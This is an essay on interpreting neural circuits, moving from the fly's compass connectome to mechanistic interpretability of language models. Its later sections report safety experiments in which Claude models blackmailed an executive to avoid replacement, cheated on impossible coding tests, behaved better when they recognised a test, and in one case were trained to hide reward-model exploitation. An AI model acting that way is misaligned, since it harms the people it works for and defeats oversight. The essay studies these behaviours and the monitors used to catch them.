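Many people find the fly's ring more convincing than the ring of activity that researchers extracted from recordings of the mouse thalamus. Elber-Dorozko argues in *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain* (2026) that the history of the brain justifies this judgment.

The argument starts from inference to the best explanation, in which a fact supports whichever hypothesis best explains it. Suppose certain neurons respond to heading, and the hypothesis is that their function is to represent heading. If "function" means the job the neurons do now, the hypothesis can't explain why they respond to heading, because their responses are what enable them to do that job. Similarly, people use mercury in thermometers because it expands when heated, so its use in thermometers can't explain why it expands.

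If flies with these neurons survived better because the neurons represented heading, that history of selection helps explain why the neurons are there and respond as they do. The fly's neurons sit in a ring in order of preferred heading, and Elber-Dorozko thinks it is hard to imagine how such a structure could arise unless selection had shaped it to represent heading. In the mouse, head-direction cells are scattered among other cells, and nobody can predict a cell's preferred direction from its position. Their responses might be a by-product of something a larger population does.

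This is a plausible account of why the fly's ring impresses people, but selection would also produce an orderly relay. If each wedge of the ring sent a neuron to the matching place in a second ring, the second ring would be just as orderly, even though it only copied the heading. The anatomical order therefore supports the idea that the neurons have something to do with heading, but it doesn't show that they maintain it. The experiment that blocked the E-PG neurons' output is much better evidence of that.

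Disordered connections are also weak evidence against a ring attractor. Clark and colleagues built networks from the measured responses of head-direction cells. The connection strengths looked disordered, but large networks of this kind were equivalent to a classical ring attractor. Their symmetry was visible only in the eigenvalues of the connection matrix. Elber-Dorozko accepts that a scattered ring could work as well as a physical one, and claims only that a scattered ring gives us less reason to infer a function.

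Elber-Dorozko also rejects the more familiar view that a model gains support when its predictions come true, arguing that models of cognition can't predict what neurons will look like. The compass seems to be a counterexample. The ring attractor model predicted cells that respond to both turning and heading and connect back to the ring with an offset, though it didn't predict that the ring would be a physical one, and the locust's is a crescent. The prediction about the cells could have failed, so its success supports the model whether or not we know of any history of selection.

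### What wiring leaves open

A connectome shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong each synapse is. Suppose a neuron has ten synapses onto itself, and its activity fades with time constant τ without feedback. If each synapse feeds back 5% of the neuron's activity, the total feedback is 0.5, and the time constant becomes 2τ. If each feeds back 9.9%, the time constant is 100τ. If each feeds back 11%, activity grows. The connectome is the same in all three cases, but only in the second does the neuron have a useful memory.

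*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examines this problem in larger networks. The researchers trained a "student" network to reproduce what a "teacher" network, which stands for the real brain, does. Both networks have the same connections, but properties such as the excitability of their neurons can differ. The student often learned the task with different internal activity from the teacher's. Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons could be enough to remove this ambiguity.

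The fly's compass has the same ambiguity. Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, grouped the E-PG neurons into eight units and the Δ7 neurons into another eight. They then converted synapse counts into strengths:

strength = scale factor × number of synapses

There were four scale factors, one for each combination of sending and receiving cell type. The question was whether any choice of these four numbers would let the bump rest at every angle.

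A simplified example shows what this requires. Suppose that four neighbouring E-PG units are active. Counting the effects that pass through Δ7 neurons, each unit excites its immediate neighbours with strength 0.707, has no net effect on units two places away, and inhibits units three places away with strength 0.707. Two patterns then reproduce themselves exactly:

(1, 2.41, 2.41, 1) and (−1, −0.41, 0.41, 1)

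The second pattern can't occur alone, because neurons can't fire at negative rates, but it can combine with the first. Their sum is (0, 2, 2.83, 2), a bump centred on the third unit instead of midway between the second and third. Adding less of the second pattern centres the bump between those two positions. If the connections let the second pattern fade, the bump would always slide back to the midpoint.

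Biswas and colleagues found three quite different solutions for the fly's wiring, with eight, six or four of the Δ7 units active. All three produced nearly the same E-PG activity and fitted recordings from four flies about equally well. Recordings of Δ7 activity could in principle distinguish the three solutions.

About 15% of randomly generated wiring diagrams with the same eightfold symmetry could also be tuned into ring attractors. The fact that the fly's wiring can support a ring attractor is therefore only modest evidence for the theory.

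Other circuits may be easier to understand from their wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used wiring to generate detailed hypotheses about how a circuit works. They found that this is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is typical in brains.

### Nine versions of one circuit

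Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, tested how much a model depends on the connectome it is built from. They compared maps of the compass from four flies with five alternative maps of the same flies that differed only in how researchers processed the images. Switching the synapse-detection software changed one fly's map about 80% as much as switching between the two most similar flies.

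They then trained networks on each fly's wiring to remember a heading for 40 time steps after a cue disappeared. Training could adjust the strength of each neuron's or cell type's output, but not the synapse counts. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task and 31 of these met strict criteria for a ring attractor, but the networks were extremely fragile.

| Test | Error in remembered heading |
|---|---|
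| Original wiring | 0.3–1.6° |
| All weights changed by 1% | 10.3–27.9° |
| All weights changed by 2% | 20.5–50.9° |
| Another map of the same fly, with more of its weak connections | 13–74° |
| Another fly's wiring (medians for each pair of flies) | 82–92° |
| Guessing | 90° |

Strengthening every connection by 1% would barely affect an ideal ring attractor. In the cosine model with J1 = 4 and J0 = 2, the bump becomes about 0.7% taller, and the active part of the ring narrows from 180° to 179.1°, where feedback again balances decay. The connections remain symmetrical, so the bump can still rest anywhere on the ring.

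A ring with few neurons can't adjust as smoothly. In the six-neuron ring with J1 = 4, the same change raises the feedback on a small shift from 1 to 1.01. A bump that starts 10° from the nearest neuron would drift to about 15° from it after 40τ.

The trained networks had more than 400 neurons, but their connections were uneven, so training had to adjust the connection strengths to cancel the unevenness. A uniform change can upset this balance. For example, strengthening every connection by 1% strengthens a route through two connections by about 2%, while the network's constant inputs stay the same. Yad and Nabila attribute the failures to the fine-tuning problem.

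Real flies differ by far more than 1% and still have working compasses, so each brain must either tune itself or rely on something that these models lack. The failed transplants therefore don't show that one fly's compass would be incompatible with another's brain. Yad and Nabila tried two remedies. Training with random noise made the networks more tolerant, but at a medium noise level it raised their error on their own wiring from 0.6° to 11.7°. In noise-trained networks, readjusting about 30 cell-type strengths after a transplant reduced the typical error from 45° to 8° when the two maps differed only in filtering, but from 88° to just 57° when they came from different flies.

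Training can also make unsuitable wiring look suitable. In a pilot study, the researchers moved 70% of the connections in one fly's map before training. The resulting networks still stored headings to within 5°, although on a distorted loop instead of a round ring. A trained network's success on the real wiring is therefore little evidence that this wiring is specially suited to the task.

### Adding on a circle

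AI researchers know the sign and size of every weight in a model, so they don't have to estimate synapse strengths or worry about missed connections. But they still have to work out what the weights compute. In an early success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they found that it does this by adding angles.

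The method is easier to follow with 7 in place of 113. Put the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, 51.4° apart. To add 4 and 5, add their angles:

205.7° + 257.1° = 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°

That is the position of 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point.

| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
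| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this near-tie by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart respectively. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores −1.97.

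Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. They applied it to the embedding, the table of weights that turns each number into a vector, and found only six frequencies of any size. The weights leading to the output contained just five, each with a sine and a cosine. This suggested that the network multiplies sines and cosines to add angles, using the identity

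cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The researchers then tested the suggestion while the network was running. The predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variation in activity along the directions that the output weights read. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Reading weights also depends on looking for the right pattern. Networks that multiply instead of adding had seemed to use nearly every frequency, with no simple method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplication can be done by adding exponents. For example, if we keep only remainders after dividing by 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9, then subtract 6 because the powers repeat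 every six steps. The answer is 3³, or 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the numbers were arranged by exponent, the network's weights also showed a few clear frequencies.

Even an obvious circle may not show which algorithm a network uses. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe two circuits that start from the same circular embedding. The "clock" adds the two angles, as above. The "pizza" averages the two points, which for 4 and 5 gives a point at 231.4°, and later neurons compute the answer from that point. Both circuits can exist in one network. McCracken and colleagues argue that they are versions of a single, more abstract method, so whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is.

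### Can training take the place of selection?

Elber-Dorozko's argument might seem to apply to AI models, because training keeps changes to the weights that reduce the model's errors. A circle in the weights would then be evidence of a function, just as the fly's ring is.

Training adjusts all the weights together, and it can produce or preserve order that a particular calculation doesn't need. In Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, the embedding had six orderly frequencies, but later parts made significant use of only five. Perhaps the sixth had been useful earlier in training, or perhaps it never was. Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama does its addition without its circle of weekdays.

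A model's history is much easier to study than a fly's, because researchers can save copies of the model's weights throughout training. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the circular method, and finally lost the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only in the last stage. Researchers could use such copies to check whether an orderly structure grew while it was improving performance. They would still have to intervene on the finished model to find out whether it uses the structure.

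### How a language model knows when a line is full

Weights can also explain part of a much larger model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

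The researchers found that the activation at each token encodes the number of characters so far in the current line, along a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Activations at the tokens that end earlier lines encode the width of those lines on a similar curve. The model has to compare the two to calculate how much room is left.

An attention head does this. It uses one set of weights to turn the current token's activation into a query and another to turn each earlier token's activation into a key. It attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Suppose each curve were a simple circle with 2° per character, and a head's weights rotated the character count forward by 10°. The match would then be

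cos(2° × (characters left − 5)).

It would be best with five characters left, whatever the width of the line.

The real weights do something very similar. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for each character count and each line width, then compared the probes' directions before and after applying the head's weights. At first, the best match was between equal counts and widths, but the cosine was only about 0.25. Applying the weights shifted the best match to a count and a slightly larger width, and raised the cosine to almost 1. The weights of a random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters are left.

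This is stronger evidence about readout than a probe alone, because the head's weights show that a specific later component can compare the count with the line width. But the researchers needed recorded activations to train the probes, and they found the head by tracing how the model handled particular prompts. They also report that their earlier probing and patching made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

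They then tested the account by removing the dimensions that hold the character count. This greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. They also replaced the count with the average activation for a different count, which changed whether the model broke the line in the aluminum example.

A head's weights are the same for every text, but its attention varies because all the earlier tokens compete for it. Gurnee and colleagues found sequences of characters that disrupt the model's sense of line length by diverting the attention of these heads. A researcher who read only the weights could therefore establish that a head can compare the two curves, but not that it is doing so in a particular text. Similarly, the fly's P-EN2 neurons have the same connections in darkness as in the light, yet the bump depends on them far more in darkness.

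Missing connections allow firmer conclusions. The P-EG neurons have no synapses onto the E-PG neurons in the ring, so they can't excite them there through direct chemical signals under any conditions. If an attention head's weights cancel a direction completely, that head can't read that direction, whatever the text. Connections can be ruled out this way less often in a transformer, because most components read from and write to the same residual stream. A direction that one head can't read may still reach the output through another.

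## Claims about released language models, judged by these tests

Most of the language models in these experiments had openly available weights. Anthropic can also read and change the activations of its commercial Claude models. Its researchers have published evidence that Claude uses unspoken words as steps in its reasoning, that representations of emotion affect its behaviour, and that it can sometimes report a concept that an experimenter has put into its activations.

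### Unspoken steps in an answer

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model could first identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) tests whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this.

They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in one token's activation alters the final activations at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers, J. Apart from a rescaling step, a word's score is

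score = u · (J h)

where h is the activation and u is the word's row in the model's output weights. A high score means that the activation tends to make the model write that word, either immediately or later. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

The researchers then swapped "spider" for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. For example, if the two directions are at right angles and the activation has a component of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

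They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The predicted answer became the most likely one in 70% of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A general disturbance would rarely produce the predicted answer, such as the right number of legs for an ant.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the answer, 8.

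The researchers also built representations of concepts by averaging activations instead of using the lens. They split each representation into two parts, one that a few word directions could reconstruct and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did this in two tasks. In one, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it answered 90 two-step questions.

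| What they swapped | Replacement among the five likeliest names | Predicted answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part made of word directions | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming task, all the changes had the same size, so size can't explain the difference. The remainder held about 93% of the variance in that task and 85–90% in the other, yet it had much less influence on the answers. The last row is harder to interpret because holding the word directions at their original values both stops the new concept from entering them and keeps the old concept there, where it may oppose the swap. Holding them at an average value would separate these effects.

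Another experiment resembles the comparison between the sun and the stripe in flies. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without stating their language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. The model answered that the passage was in French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's output about equally often in all these tasks, so decoding could not have shown which tasks used the representation.

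The swap left the passage's tokens unchanged, so the model could have used them to continue in Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside commentary, interprets the result as showing that the model has two routes for using the same fact and that the intervention disrupts only one.

The effect also depended on the concept. The researchers asked four kinds of question about each of several countries, months, animals and number words, and made the same swap for all four. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, country swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. The researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions that the lens misses.

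For countries and many of the two-step questions, this is good evidence that the concept is present and that later layers read it out. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges, as Liu and Chen did, would help rule out a hidden pathway.

The swaps don't show that the model maintains the concept, because the researchers imposed the new value across a band of layers, much as the light kept supplying a goal to the fly's FC2 neurons. The researchers did find something that looks like an attractor. When they gave the model a mixture of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activation was usually close to one country or the other. However, as with the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found, a steep response can produce this pattern without any settling.

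The paper compares these word directions to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes at once. In a commentary on the theory and its application to Claude, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark but examine where the comparison fails. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues themselves acknowledge one major difference: recurrent loops are thought to sustain the brain's workspace, but a transformer has no such loops within a single run.

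### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. They averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

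The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. When the researchers raised the painkiller dose in a user's message from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers.

They then steered the model in two kinds of safety test. In the first, an AI system learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the second, the model has to write code that passes tests no legitimate solution can pass, so it can either admit that it failed or cheat. The table gives the results for one scenario of each kind. Each steering vector's length was 5% of the average length of an activation.

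| Push | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with a 10% push away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with a 10% push toward it. In one steered example, the model cheated but its writing showed no sign of desperation.

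Steering toward other emotions provides a control. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so neither steering in general nor unpleasant emotion in general explains the increase. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail at low strength but increased it less at high strength, where the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company and gave up its leverage.

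These results support the claim that later processing reads something from the "desperate" direction. They are weaker evidence about how much that direction matters in ordinary use, because the researchers predicted which way behaviour would change but not by how much. A stricter test would be to replace the "desperate" component in one run with its value from a calmer run and predict how far the rate of blackmail should fall. The blackmail experiments also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test.

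The same study tested a more quantitative prediction about preferences. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. They measured how strongly each emotion vector's activity correlated with these scores, then steered with 35 of the vectors. The correlations were good predictors of the effects of steering (r = 0.85). Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, which on the usual Elo scale turns an even choice into a 77% preference. But the vectors added were half the length of an average activation, ten times as strong as those in the table.

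Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state, which would be closer to a maintained value. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. The classifier was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers suspect the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. They found no good evidence of a persistent state, though the model may recover a character's emotion from earlier tokens when needed. They stress that their results do not imply the model feels anything.

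### Reporting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude could report accurately on its own activations by injecting known concepts into them and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. According to a summary of the paper, the best model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

One objection is that injecting a concept may simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small open models by measuring

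shift = (yes − no with the injection) − (yes − no without it)

where "yes" and "no" are the logits of the two answers. If the shift is 2 for a question about injected thoughts and also 2 for an unrelated question, the injection has only made the model more agreeable. That general shift explained the whole effect in these models.

Low false-positive rates don't answer this objection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports that models never claimed to detect a thought on trials without an injection, but a bias toward "yes" caused by the injection would also be absent from those trials. Lindsey's control experiment on Claude Opus 4.1 is a better reply, because injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* accepts that larger models may not have the problem.

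Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise a different objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They replicated the detection result in large open models, but found that the models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. When the models were wrong, they tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple.

The workspace study partly addresses this for Claude. The researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the experiment tested only whether it could name the concept. It named the injected concept in most trials. When they ablated the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relayed the word directions, the success rate fell from 54% to 9%, while ablating the same number of random heads did not reduce it. Some success was to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their tendency to make the model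 write a word, but the model wrote the word only at the point in its report where the concept's name belonged.

Size-matched controls are also evidence against the explanation that models simply respond to any disturbance. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked three open models to identify the position. All three were right more often than the 10% expected from guessing, but their accuracy stayed below 10% when the injected directions were random and of the same size.

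The experiments therefore show that an injected state can affect a later report, and sometimes determine its content, but they don't show how. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own internal state or only respond to an irregularity and then describe it. The injected states are also artificial, so the experiments don't show that ordinary reports depend on ordinary states. Researchers could test this by swapping natural activations between two runs and checking whether the reports change as predicted.

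### Monitoring a state and explaining an action

Stanford's Luo Lab suggests that the emotion experiments support a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention for language models. Monitoring and intervention need different evidence. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the state of interest, even if the model never uses that signal. In the lamp-following animal, unit C would have been an excellent monitor of the lamp's position, although it had no effect on the animal's turning. Explaining why a model acted requires evidence that the model used the state.

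Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters for both purposes. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's activations during a blackmail test. Without intervention, statements that the scenario was a test appeared in the model's reasoning in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs. After the researchers ablated directions associated with artificial situations, such statements appeared in 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 blackmail attempts would fall in the ablated group only about once in 10,000 times.

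Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the ablation may have damaged something else, such as the model's general caution. Ablating an equally large set of unrelated directions would test this. The researchers describe no such control alongside the result, so it is moderate evidence that the representation is causally used. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the ablated runs, and the researchers conclude that evaluation awareness was one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one.

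To test the lens as a monitor, they turned two of these words into a score and applied it to transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6. They compared the score with a separate method, which translates activations into written descriptions and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The score separated these positions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853.

The score separates the two groups well, but flagged positions are so rare that most alarms would be false. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about 26% of the others, giving about 158 correct alarms and 24,000 false ones. The score could still help people decide which transcripts to read first. The comparison method can also be wrong, so the AUROC measures agreement between two tools rather than accuracy.

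Models with a known hidden objective provide a better standard. Researchers trained one such model to exploit biases in the automated scoring used during training, and to conceal this. On ordinary, unrelated prompts, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in this model but never in a comparison model without the objective. This is useful evidence that the lens can serve as a monitor, even without an intervention.

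Evidence that a model uses a signal can still help a monitor's designers. Further training could remove an unused copy of a signal without changing the behaviour it accompanied, but removing a signal that the behaviour depends on should change the behaviour too, unless the model develops another way to produce it. Even a signal that the model uses in some tasks can be missing in others. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could break lines at the right width when the lens found no trace of the character count. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that monitoring these word directions would catch every harmful plan, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass them.

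Explaining a single action is harder still. In the blackmail scenario, pushing the model away from "desperate" reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 0%, so it would probably have prevented blackmail in almost every ordinary run where it occurred. But pushing toward "calm" did the same, and a treatment can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does with a headache. To show that desperation caused the blackmail in a particular run, researchers would have to return to the point just before the decision, lower only the "desperate" component to a level found in similar runs without blackmail, and generate the rest many times. They would also need to repeat the run without the change, since the blackmail might not have happened again anyway.
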